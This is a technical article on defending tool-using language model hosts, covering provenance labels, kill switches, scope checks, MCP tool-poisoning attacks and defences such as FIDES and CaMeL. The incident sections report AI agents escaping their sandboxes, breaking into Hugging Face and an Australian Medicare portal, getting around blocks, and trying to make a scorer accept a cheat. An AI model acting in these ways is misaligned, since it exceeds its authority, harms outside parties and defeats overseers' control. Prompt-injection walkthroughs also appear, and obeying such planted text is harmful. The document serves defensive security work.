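# Kill switches, provenance envelopes and scope-drift detection for tool-using language model hosts

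## The host, its tool calls and what can go wrong

A large language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot by itself send an email, change a database or pay anyone. In a product that does these things, an ordinary program around the model collects the text the model will read, sends it to the model, parses the reply and carries out any action the reply specifies. That program is the host, which developers also call a harness or a scaffold. The term "agent" now usually means a model working through a host on a task with tools.

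A host's developers may have no influence over the model's training and no reliable way to predict what the model will propose, but every action should still pass through the host's code. Three mechanisms rely on this. A provenance envelope is a record the host attaches to an input, stating where the input came from, how it arrived and the level of trust the host assigns to it. A kill switch stops an agent's work from having further effects, regardless of what the model does. Scope-drift checks detect when an agent goes beyond what its operator authorised. The main appeal of these mechanisms is that they don't require a better model, though they do require the host to work as its developers think it does.

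### The agent loop

Take an invented shop. Its support agent has the job of answering a ticket about a late parcel, and the host offers the model four tools: `read_ticket`, `read_order`, `send_email` and `issue_refund`. Shop policy requires a member of staff to approve every refund. The work proceeds in a loop:

1. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see at this step: the shop's standing instructions, the task, and a description of each tool with the arguments it takes.
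2. The model returns a proposed tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it is `read_ticket` with the ticket's number.
3. The host parses the proposal, decides whether to allow it, and executes it.
4. The host adds the result, in this case the customer's message, to the context and calls the model again.

The model then proposes `read_order`, which returns that the parcel left the warehouse a week ago, and the model proposes an email to the customer. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call, or when the host reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

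Only step 3 touches the outside world. Until the host acts on it, a refund is a few words of text, and the host can drop it at no cost. (There is an exception. Some model providers execute certain tools, such as web search, on their own servers before the reply ever reaches the developer's program. For those calls the provider is the host, and the developer's checks come too late.)

Many of the problems start at step 4, when the customer's message joins the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions. Providers mark the parts of a context by role and train models to give the roles different weight, but a model can still fail to do so.

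A run is one execution of an agent on one task, including any sub-agents it starts. Each run has an identifier so that someone can stop all of it at once. A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the host, such as a sent email or a paid refund. `read_order` has no side effects if it only reads orders, as its name suggests. A tool that fetches web pages is riskier, because the address it requests can carry data out. The commit point is the moment after which the tool alone can no longer take back a side effect. If the shop's mail tool holds each message for thirty seconds before handing it to the mail server, the commit point comes at the end of those thirty seconds. A stop that arrives in the twentieth second still works, but after the commit point the shop can only send an apology. After a refund's commit point, `issue_refund` cannot reverse it, but the shop may still be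 able to recover the money through the bank or by asking for it back.

Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The host, which is the application that runs the model, contains one client for each connection. Each client connects to one server, a separate program that offers tools or data. The shop might have one server for its ticket system and another for payments. Each server supplies descriptions of its tools, and the host puts them into the model's context. When the model proposes a call, the client forwards it to the server, which performs it. The protocol standardises these messages but leaves control over whether a call goes ahead to the host. It also allows tool descriptions, which the model reads alongside the shop's instructions, to come from a third party.

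All of this matters for complete mediation, the condition that no side effect can happen without passing the gate. The gate is the component that must release each side effect before the host performs it. The shop's approval rule for refunds depends on this condition. If the payments server also accepts requests from a script that the agent can start, the agent can use that script to issue refunds without approval.

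### Three causes of harm

The ticket about the parcel has one more line below the complaint, a request to send the refund to an account that does not belong to the customer on the order. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its operator. The attacker can do this through a contact form, without access to the shop's systems.

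Suppose the model follows the attacker's instructions and proposes `issue_refund` with the attacker's account. The approval rule requires a member of staff to check the refund, but that may not stop it. They see a real order, a late parcel, a plausible amount and an account number. To decide correctly, they need to know that the account number came from the ticket's text rather than the order record, and nothing on the screen shows this. Provenance metadata records where the number came from. It also lets the host enforce a rule that a payee's account may never come from a ticket, so the host can refuse the refund without anyone judging whether the text looks suspicious.

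The run can still cause harm without the planted line, even if the customer is honest. Suppose the model finds the parcel late, looks up forty other orders with the same courier to see whether there is a general delay, and emails those customers as well. The task needed only one ticket, one order and one reply. Every input came from a source that the shop trusts for this purpose, so a provenance check would not flag anything. The host can catch this overreach only by comparing the run with its authorised scope, meaning the data, tools, objectives and time span that the shop set for it outside the model. Such overreach is common enough that researchers have measured its rate in several settings.

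The remaining cause lies in the host. For example, the model behaves correctly and a human approves a legitimate refund, but the payment service is slow to answer. The host times out, assumes the request failed and sends it again, so the customer gets the money twice. Or a member of staff presses stop while an email is in the mail tool's queue, and the host ends the loop but leaves the queue running, so the email is still sent. A more capable or better-behaved model would not prevent either failure. Ordinary engineering helps: a gate that every side effect must pass through, an idempotency key (an identifier that stays the same across retries, so that the payment service carries out the action only once), and tests with a scripted model that returns fixed tool calls, so that any failure can be traced to the host.

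Provenance labels mainly address injection, and scope checks mainly address overreach. The kill switch limits the damage from any cause, provided that a person or an automated check notices the damage before the run ends. All three mechanisms are host code, so a fault in the host can disable the protections against injection and overreach. Stop controls in existing agent frameworks do let some actions through.

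### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Real incidents usually involve more than one of these causes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI field. The fullest first-hand account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a flaw in a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on tasks like these improvised a message board on a shared internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

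An agent in a training run left a first note for other agents on May 12, and late in May an OpenAI team saw two warning signs, the messaging and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not learn of either. Their team rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board, and evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents had regained both the board and internet access. From July 11 they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, eventually dozens of them, and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began to stop the active ExploitGym runs only after its own security alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It connected the runs to Hugging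 Face the next day and went public on July 21.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside check on this account. For it, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, a short time for an incident of this size. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents were involved between July 7 and 13, and that they had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They spent the following days trying to get the scorer to accept it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so this effort did not improve their scores.

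This appears to be overreach, since no outsider attacked the agents and their task did not extend to Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own post-mortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But one episode looks a lot like injection, in which a model takes text from a source without authority as an order. An agent had already noted in its written reasoning that the task did not cover harm to real outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation in its reasoning and carried on.

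A provenance envelope could have marked that message as tool output from a source with no authority to approve actions. The mark would have helped only if a rule had required the host to check it before the next action. This case is harder than the shop's, where the host receives a call to `issue_refund` with an amount and an account. When an agent may run any code in a sandbox, the host receives a command whose side effects happen across the network. Complete mediation then has to hold at the network boundary, and in July it did not.

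The host was to blame for more than that boundary. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour. In a test that the company built afterwards, the propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model works in the production ChatGPT harness with its system prompt. This is good evidence that a model's surroundings strongly affect its behaviour, but it does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt, and the model can still attempt a compromise.

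OpenAI has since changed its rule for stopping. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown. Thirty minutes is reasonable for a person woken at night, but it is longer than the six-minute deadline in the "GO" message.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

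The other case began with a harmless-sounding task. According to the company, as reported in News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, places the breach in the early morning of June 19, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data there. It also created a small test file on the server, although the task called only for reading.

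Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported access to individual patients' records; the portal holds aggregate statistics. In its first notice to the agency, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but A News reports that the company's later statement lists credentials among the things accessed.

*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent had met blocks and found a way around them. Such refusals normally come back to the agent as tool results, so the host handles them too. If the host checks for drift, a denied request followed by another route to the same data is about as clear a sign as it is likely to get.

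Nothing detected this breach in time to stop it. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, almost eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of training and evaluation runs. A kill switch would have been useless by then because the damage was already done. The company did not email the agency until September 10, and it used an address for tip-offs from the public. Information Age reports that staff first saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Albanese made it public on September 24. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

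Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this helped OpenAI warn the New South Wales state government within 48 hours about another improper access, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Australia now plans to require AI companies to report immediately when one of their models acts out of control. The government's announcement does not define "out of control".

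## The provenance envelope and what it records about each input

The member of staff who checks the refund cannot see that the account number came from the customer's message. The host could show them, because it knows how the message arrived. It only has to write this down when `read_ticket` returns, before it passes the text to the model. For the message in the late-parcel ticket, the record could look like this (the format is as invented as the shop, and the long values are shortened):

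```json
{
  "id": "input-7",
  "run": "run-58",
  "source": "contact form, sender not verified",
  "channel": "ticket server, read_ticket, field 'message'",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:22Z",
  "content_hash": "sha256:7be1...c09d",
  "parents": [],
  "integrity": "untrusted",
  "confidentiality": "customer-private",
  "signature": { "key": "host-key-3", "value": "kQ3v...8A==" }
}
```

The `id` lets other envelopes refer to this one, and `run` holds the run's identifier.

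The `source` field records who wrote the content, as far as the host can establish. Here, that is anyone who can open the contact form. The form asks for a name and an email address, but the sender types both, so the host treats them as part of the message rather than as evidence of who sent it.

`channel` is the route by which the content arrived. It needs its own field because one tool can return text by several authors. For example, `read_ticket` might return a ticket number from the shop's software, a colleague's note and the customer's message. With a single envelope for the whole result, the host would have to trust all of it as little as the customer's message. One envelope per field works better, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this practical. *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, lets a server declare a schema for its results and return them as structured data.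 The host can then identify where the customer's message begins and ends, although a value that fits the schema can still be false.

The host sets `retrieved_at` from its own clock. Orders change, so the host may need to refuse a refund based on an order it fetched yesterday.

`content_hash` is a fingerprint that the host computes from the exact bytes of the message. If someone edits the ticket after the model has read it, the new text no longer matches the hash. But anyone who obtains the log can recover a short hashed value, such as an account number, by hashing every possible value until one matches.

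`parents` lists the inputs from which this one derives. The customer typed the message, so the list is empty. If the model later writes a summary of the ticket and the order, the summary gets an envelope that lists both as parents. Otherwise the host could not trace the attacker's account number back to the message once the model had paraphrased it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes the inputs that influence an action from the evidence that supports it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. `parents` records only influence, and usually only possible influence, because the host cannot see which inputs the model used.

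The `integrity` and `confidentiality` fields together form the label, which the host's rules check. The integrity value limits what the content may influence, and the confidentiality value limits who may receive it. An input often ranks high on one and low on the other. For example, the customer's message is untrusted but private, while the shop's published returns policy is trusted but public. The other fields help the host choose the label and let a person check that choice afterwards. The next section covers how labels pass from one input to the next and which tool calls they block.

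The `signature` field matters once envelopes leave the host's memory, for example when they enter a queue or go to a sub-agent on another machine. The host signs all the other fields with a key that the agent's tools cannot reach. Changing `untrusted` to `trusted` in transit, or moving the envelope to another run, invalidates the signature. This protection seems to be rare in practice; Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the work they surveyed.

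### Marks in the text and metadata beside it

A host can put provenance information inside the text, for example by enclosing the customer's message in opening and closing tags that mark it as unverified. The model may then give the message less weight, but it may also disregard the tags, since it processes them as more text. An attacker can type a closing tag into the contact form and put an instruction after it, so that the instruction appears to be outside the message. The host can prevent this by escaping any tags in the message or by using a fresh random string in each tag, but the effect of the tags still depends on the model.

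The alternative is to keep the envelope separate from the text, as data that only the host's code reads. Nothing the customer types can alter it, so the rule against payee accounts from tickets holds however persuasive the message is. This is clearly the better place for enforcement, but it doesn't improve the model's judgement. A model that cannot tell the customer's words from the shop's may keep proposing the same bad refund, and the host will keep refusing it while an honest customer waits for an answer.

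A host can use both placements at once, using the tags to inform the model and basing its rules on the envelope. The host should generate the tags from the envelope so that the two always match.

MCP does not define such an envelope. The current version dates from July 28, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its annotations for returned content cover the intended audience, priority and time of last modification, but not the author or level of trust. The modification time is only the server's claim, so it cannot replace `retrieved_at`.

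Developers who want to record more can use `_meta`, a field for custom data. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog recommends it when one organisation runs both the server and the client, but warns that off-the-shelf clients will not read keys they were not built to handle. According to the glossary of Zuplo, a vendor of API software, the protocol reserves any key prefix whose second part is `mcp` or `modelcontextprotocol`, so `com.example.mcp/` is allowed but `com.mcp.tools/` is not. The changelog for the July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also documents `_meta` keys for trace identifiers, which let an operator match the host's record of a call to the server's. These identifiers help investigators after an incident but carry no information about trust.

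### Who may assign a label

The host directly observes only which connection delivered a result. It depends on the ticket server, for example, to report whether the sender of a ticket had logged in. The operator should therefore decide which servers' reports to trust and specify them in the host's configuration before the run starts.

The model should have no say in which inputs are promoted to a higher trust level, because once an attacker has manipulated the model, it would promote the attacker's text. Something similar happened in the Hugging Face intrusion, when one agent treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation.

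A host also cannot rely on a server's description of its own tools, because a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete files with it. MCP lets a server attach hints to each tool about whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether it reaches outside parties. A tool without hints counts as the worst case on all four, although clients vary in how strictly they apply this, according to the Model Context Protocol post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. The compromise was to call all the flags hints and require clients to distrust hints from servers they do not trust.

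A host can safely accept a claim from an unknown server only if the claim makes the host's rules stricter. If the server marks a document as sensitive, the worst outcome is an unnecessary refusal. A hostile server could cause many of these, but the operator can disconnect it. Before the host accepts a claim that loosens its rules, such as "read-only, no confirmation needed", the operator must have established trust in the server some other way.

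The envelope should identify a server by the host's own entry for that connection, because a server's name doesn't establish trust. Zuplo notes that the fields that identify clients and servers are self-reported and unverified, and according to the Model Context Protocol specification, two servers may have the same name. Encryption certificates are of limited help, because an attacker can get a valid one for a domain that the attacker owns (Metere, 2026, *Attested Tool-Server Admission*).

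In March 2026, five proposals for new MCP annotations or related features were open. The most relevant, number 1913, was a draft by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI who had run into gaps when they used MCP in production. It would let servers mark the data they return as private, sensitive or possibly malicious, and attribute it to a source. The ticket server has no standard way to report that a message came from the contact form, and this proposal would provide one. But the server would still supply the marks itself, so each host would still need a list of servers whose marks it accepts.

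### Tool descriptions as inputs

The model reads the servers' tool descriptions before it proposes its first call. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) stresses that these descriptions influence which tool the model picks and how it fills in the arguments. Suppose the company behind the shop's payments server adds a sentence to the description of `issue_refund`, asking for the customer's full message history in the "reason" field. The shop would send private messages to the payments company without any planted ticket, and every call would look like a normal refund.

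A tool definition therefore needs an envelope like any other input. Its source is the payments server and its channel is the tool listing. The host computes a single hash over the name, description and schema. A member of staff reads and approves the definition, and the host records the approval against that hash. The approval should not be tied to the tool's name, because a server can pass the review with a harmless description and change it later. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

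MCP has a notification for changes to the tool list, but hosts can't rely on it as a control. Servers that support it should send it to subscribed clients, but the message contains no details of the change, and a malicious server can withhold it. Clients may also work from a cached copy of the list, for five minutes in the specification's example. So the host has to compare hashes itself whenever it fetches the list, and withdraw any tool that no longer matches until someone has reviewed it.

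This is easy to build and catches every change to the text, but a corrected spelling mistake triggers the same alarm as an attack. With dozens of third-party tools, staff may soon approve changes without reading them.

Two servers can also offer tools with the same name. Metere describes an attack in which a hostile server registers the name of a legitimate tool, so that the host sends calls to the hostile server instead. The specification recommends that clients prefix each tool name with a server identifier, and this identifier should again be the host's own.

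Rostamzadeh and colleagues sorted known MCP attacks by the component best placed to stop them, then mapped existing defences onto the same categories. Most focus on tools. The host is among the layers with persistent gaps, although it is the last point where code can inspect a call before the tool runs.

### What a signature adds

Hashes show that a definition has changed since the shop approved it, but not who wrote it. To help establish that, the author can sign the definition with a private key, and the host can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes, so nobody has altered them since.

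A valid signature does not prove that the content is safe or true. If a shop's ticket server signed every message it delivered, an attacker's request for a refund would also carry a valid signature. The same limit applies to signed records of an agent's actions. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a system that checks each tool call against a written policy inside protected hardware and signs the outcome. That signature does not show that the policy was right. The hardware can also be attacked, and researchers have extracted the signing keys from fully patched machines using equipment that cost under $1,000, though they needed physical access.

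Metere, whose company develops an agent called Enclawed, proposes an MCP extension with which a host can check a server's identity before it uses any of the server's tools. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. For the shop's payments server it might contain:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.payments",
  "publisher": "example-payments-ltd",
  "version": "2.3.1",
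  "clearance": "restricted",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["payments.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-payments-2026",
  "signature": "<base64 signature>"
}
```

`clearance` is the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle, on a scale such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. The signature covers all the other fields in a fixed order, so that signer and host work from the same bytes. The host performs eight checks and refuses the server at the first failure:

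1. The document has the right form, and its capabilities include `mcp-server`.
2. It names a key and carries a signature.
3. The key is in the host's trust root, the set of public keys that the operator chose beforehand.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The operator allows this key to vouch for the clearance that the document claims.
6. The signature is valid.
7. The clearance is at least as high as the data requires.
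8. If the document lists addresses, the host is connected to one of them.

The fifth check prevents servers from promoting themselves. Without it, any company with a recognised key could sign a claim to the highest clearance.

Passing all eight admits the server but authorises none of its tools. The operator also keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server. If the payments server offers `change_payout_account` but the list contains only `issue_refund`, the host refuses any call to `change_payout_account` before anything reaches the network.

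Metere's largest tests provide less evidence than their size suggests. The host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that a language model generated to get past the list, but it compares names exactly, so the later names tested little that the first did not. The 14,378 forged documents also add little, because the model that produced them never had a private key. A much smaller set of attacks, also written by a language model, was more useful because each forged document targeted one particular check. It exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied documents to addresses, which the eighth check now covers. The draft also has at least one inconsistency. Under its rules, hosts must ignore unknown fields, but its formal schema forbids those fields, so two careful implementers could treat the same document differently.

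Adoption is a bigger problem. Metere built the system to use Google's mail, calendar and file servers, but Google publishes no such document. Enclawed instead uses its own signed connector for them and relies mainly on the list of permitted tools. The paper names a companion proposal to MCP's maintainers, number 2809, yet elsewhere describes the extension as not yet submitted. One of the extension's two delivery routes also needs revision because it uses the reply to MCP's opening handshake, which the July version removed (Copes, *Stateless MCP*).

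For the shop, the main gap is that the document does not cover tool definitions, so the payments server can rewrite the description of `issue_refund` after admission and still pass all eight checks. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor, which would store each tool's first definition under the server's verified identity and compare later definitions with it.

### ContractGuard

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, examine what a host gains from signed definitions. They start from their earlier system, which controls which tools the model can see. It reads a contract for each tool that states what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and which authorisations it requires. From these contracts, the system works out the most efficient series of calls that reaches the goal and shows the model only the next tool in the series. If the task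 is to answer a ticket, the model never sees `issue_refund`, so it cannot call it even if it obeys every planted instruction.

All of this depends on accurate contracts. An attacker who can edit them could list `issue_refund` as needing nothing and producing a finished reply in one step. The system would then rank it as the best route and present it to the model. In the paper's tests, this forgery worked for all eight high-risk tools. Lowering a tool's risk rating alone never worked when the tool had no part in the task, because the system did not get as far as reading the rating. Reviewers of tool definitions should therefore worry most about the requirements and effects listed for each tool.

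ContractGuard, their defence, compares the contracts with a trusted reference copy in three cumulative stages. It first checks who signed a contract, and falls back on the reference copy if it doesn't trust the signer. It then compares the four fields with the reference and restores any that differ, which also catches false claims under a trusted signature. Finally, when a tool runs, it discards any result that the contract does not declare. Iyer and Babu measured how often the agent called the forbidden tool:

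| Attack | No guard | Signer check | Plus field comparison | Plus runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a shortcut | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A contract with a trusted signature claims to grant an authorisation it may not grant | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A tool grants an undeclared authorisation when it runs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

They also tried every combination of changes in their attacker model, 256 for each tool. None succeeded against the full guard. When any stage was missing, the attacker succeeded on seven of the eight tools; the eighth was one that the agent could legitimately use. The search had already found a flaw in an earlier version of the guard, which failed to detect an attacker who kept a trusted signature but emptied the list of authorisations that a tool requires. In a smaller test on six commercially hosted models, the attacks also worked without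 the guard and failed with it.

The zeros in the last column are unsurprising, because a guard that overwrites every contract with the correct version will stop attacks on contracts. The failures in the middle columns are more informative, since they show that a signature check alone leaves a host open to attack by anyone whose key it trusts. With honest contracts, the guard blocked no legitimate tool and every task succeeded, but the benchmark was symbolic and did not model the delay or engineering work of a real deployment.

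ContractGuard depends on the reference copy and assumes that the infrastructure for signing it already exists. If an attacker replaces the copy, ContractGuard will restore the attacker's values. The runtime check also happens after the tool has acted. It can keep an undeclared authorisation out of the host's records, so that no later call relies on it, but a refund the tool has already sent is past its commit point.

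## How provenance labels spread and decide which tool calls may run

An envelope describes an input when it arrives. The account number in a proposed refund comes from the model, so it has no envelope until the host creates one. The host needs a rule for labelling whatever a model or tool derives from labelled inputs, so that it can check those labels against what each tool may accept.

### The combining rule

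The shop's labels have two parts, each with two values, ordered here from less to more restrictive:

- integrity: trusted ⊑ untrusted
- confidentiality: public ⊑ customer-private

The symbol ⊑ means "is at most as restrictive as", and it holds between two labels only if it holds for both of their parts. So (trusted, public) is at the bottom of the order and (untrusted, customer-private) is at the top. Neither of the other two labels is ⊑ the other. A product review from the shop's website is (untrusted, public), so the agent may repeat it to anyone but should not act on it. An order record is (trusted, customer-private), so the agent may act on it but not publish it.

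If the model writes a text from both the review and the order record, neither label is strict enough for the result. The host needs the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both, which here is (untrusted, customer-private). This is their least upper bound, written ⊔. A lattice is an ordered set in which every two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For data *y* derived from inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*, the rule is:

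```
label(y) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(xₙ)
```

The host takes the stricter value of each part separately. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) traces the idea to Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model. Its own system ranks sources by trust and takes the minimum, which is the same rule with the order reversed.

The confidentiality part of a label can also be a list of people who may read the data. The least upper bound is the set of people who appear on every list. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent reads one email that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may read a draft based on both, so the host must not send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on the first email, the host could send him the draft without asking.

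In the late-parcel ticket, the model first summarises the customer's message and the order, then takes the account number for the refund from its summary:

| Data | Parents | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `input-7`, the customer's message | none | (untrusted, customer-private) |
| `input-8`, the order record | none | (trusted, customer-private) |
| `input-9`, the model's summary | `input-7`, `input-8` | (untrusted, customer-private) |
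| `account` in the proposed refund | `input-9` | (untrusted, customer-private) |

The shop's rule for `issue_refund` is label(`account`) ⊑ (trusted, customer-private). The call passes the confidentiality check because the payments company may receive customer data, but it fails the integrity check because `account` is labelled untrusted, which is stricter than trusted. The host therefore refuses the call before anything reaches the payments server.

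An attacker can't make the account number trusted again by adding more summaries or translations, because a least upper bound is at least as restrictive as every label that went into it. The order in which the host combines labels doesn't matter, so it can keep one running label for the whole context and update it with each new input, which takes little compute.

The table assumes that the host can trace the account number to its source. But the host cannot detect which inputs the model used, so the safe assumption is that everything in the context influenced everything the model writes. Under that assumption, the host still labels the attacker's account untrusted, but it also labels the correct account untrusted if the model copies it from the order record.

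### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Agent Framework is Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) adds the combining rule to it as middleware, meaning code that the host runs before and after each tool call. In June 2026, Microsoft still classed it as experimental and offered it only for Python, with a .NET version announced. For the shop's agent it would work like this:

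1. The developer makes `read_ticket` return the customer's message with the label untrusted and private. (FIDES has three confidentiality values: public, private, and `user_identity` for personal data and credentials.)
2. When the message enters the context, the middleware combines its label with the context's running label, which becomes untrusted and private.
3. The developer has declared that `issue_refund` does not accept an untrusted context. Other tools can have a ceiling on confidentiality. Tools that only fetch data can go on an exempt list, so that the agent can still read a second ticket.
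4. Before each call, the middleware compares the context's label with the tool's declaration. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, depending on the configuration.

In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and an attacker files a report telling it to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, which makes the context private. It then blocks the comment because the comment tool accepts only public data, so the secrets don't leak even if the model is fooled throughout.

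Developers still have to label their data well. By default, FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. This protects integrity but not confidentiality, although the documentation describes it as failing closed. If the shop forgets to label its customer database, the host will treat the records as public and let them leave through any tool that accepts public data. The documentation also describes a different fallback, in which an unlabelled tool's output takes the combined label of the tool's inputs, so developers should test which one applies. FIDES has a dry-run mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, which helps developers find mistakes before they interrupt real work.

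Microsoft has also built prototypes that use MCP's `_meta` field to carry labels between programs. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private. This is convenient but imprecise, since a private repository may contain text that an employee pasted from an outsider's email.

### CaMeL and the research behind FIDES

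FIDES began as a research system that Manuel Costa and colleagues described in May 2025, in *Securing AI agents with information-flow control*. Two months earlier, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues had proposed CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text out of planning. One model reads only the user's request and plans the steps. A second model, isolated from the first, processes the untrusted content. A custom interpreter runs the plan and checks where each value may go.

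For the shop, the plan might be to read the ticket, look up the order and refund the account on the order if the parcel is late. The attacker's line would be data for the second model and could not add a step to the plan. But support tickets vary, and a plan made before anyone reads the ticket can't easily handle a customer who wants something else.

Tests by other teams confirm that this greatly reduces the amount of useful work done. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, tested CaMeL on two benchmarks that plant injections in simulated services. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, while AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, but its utility was only 31.0%, and each run took 26.6 seconds, about six times as long as with their own system. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested CaMeL with three newer models. Its utility on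 AgentDojo was between 35% and 60%, compared with 63% to 76% without a defence, and on AgentDyn it never exceeded 4%.

The two teams disagree about how secure CaMeL is. Li and colleagues found that the worst group of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.3% of the time with one model, but 28% and 36% of the time with the other two. Both teams were promoting a competing system and had to adapt CaMeL to their own set-up, so these figures may understate what it can do. The same caution applies to FIDES, which Li and colleagues ran on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks. The attack success rate rose with all three models, from 19% to 40% with one of them. Labels that stop calls should not make attacks more successful, so I suspect the adaptation more than the method.

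### Label creep

Without the attacker's line, the same ticket comes from an honest customer whose parcel is late, and the model proposes a refund to the account on the order. FIDES refuses this refund too, because the customer wrote the message and the context is therefore still untrusted. Every run of the support agent starts with a ticket, so no run could issue a refund unless a person overrode the refusal. This is label creep, in which restrictions accumulate as the agent reads more during a run, until they block useful calls along with harmful ones. Microsoft lists it among the current limitations of FIDES.

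FIDES can turn a refusal into a request for human approval that shows the tool's name and the label that caused the refusal. This is a limited remedy, because the request would look the same for the honest refund and the fraudulent one. The member of staff would learn that the context is untrusted, which is true of every ticket, but not where the account number came from.

Li and colleagues measured how much useful work such a rule can prevent. In one arm of an experiment on 1,167 cases, their system looked only for paths from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect, and blocked the calls at the end of those paths. On AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also cut utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. On AgentDyn, utility fell from 66.7% to zero. When they added a check that could reinstate blocked calls based on what the user had authorised, utility on AgentDojo recovered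 to 65.2%. The experiment used a single model, but the drop is so large that origin alone looks like a poor reason to refuse a call.

### Keeping useful calls possible

The most direct remedy is to label each argument separately. In Microsoft's MCP prototype, a call can be untrusted as a whole while one of its arguments is trusted. For the refund, `account` could take its label from the order record and `reason` from the ticket, and the shop's rule would apply only to `account`.

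The host still has to establish where an argument came from. It could compare the account number with the one in the order record. In a stricter design, the model would return a reference, such as "the account field of `input-8`", and the host would fill in the number. The model then never writes the number, so it cannot substitute another.

This does let the ticket influence whether a refund happens, which is hard to avoid because customers write tickets to influence the shop. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sensible rule that the user or the deployment must authorise the operation and its target, while outside content may supply other values. An attacker who can affect only the reason might obtain an undeserved refund, but it would go to the real customer.

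Isolation keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. By default, FIDES stores the customer's message separately and shows the main model only a reference to it. To get information from the message, the main model sends a question to a second model, which has no tools and so cannot issue a refund even if the message contains an instruction to do so. The second model's answer is also untrusted and goes back into storage. The main model can ask to see the original message, but this makes its context untrusted.

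Limiting the answer to "late", "damaged" or "other" keeps out the attacker's account number, which a free-text summary could include. Microsoft suggests enforcing such limits with constrained decoding, which forces a model's output into a permitted form. The attacker could still get the ticket into the wrong category. Isolation also requires an extra model call and gives the main model less detail to work with.

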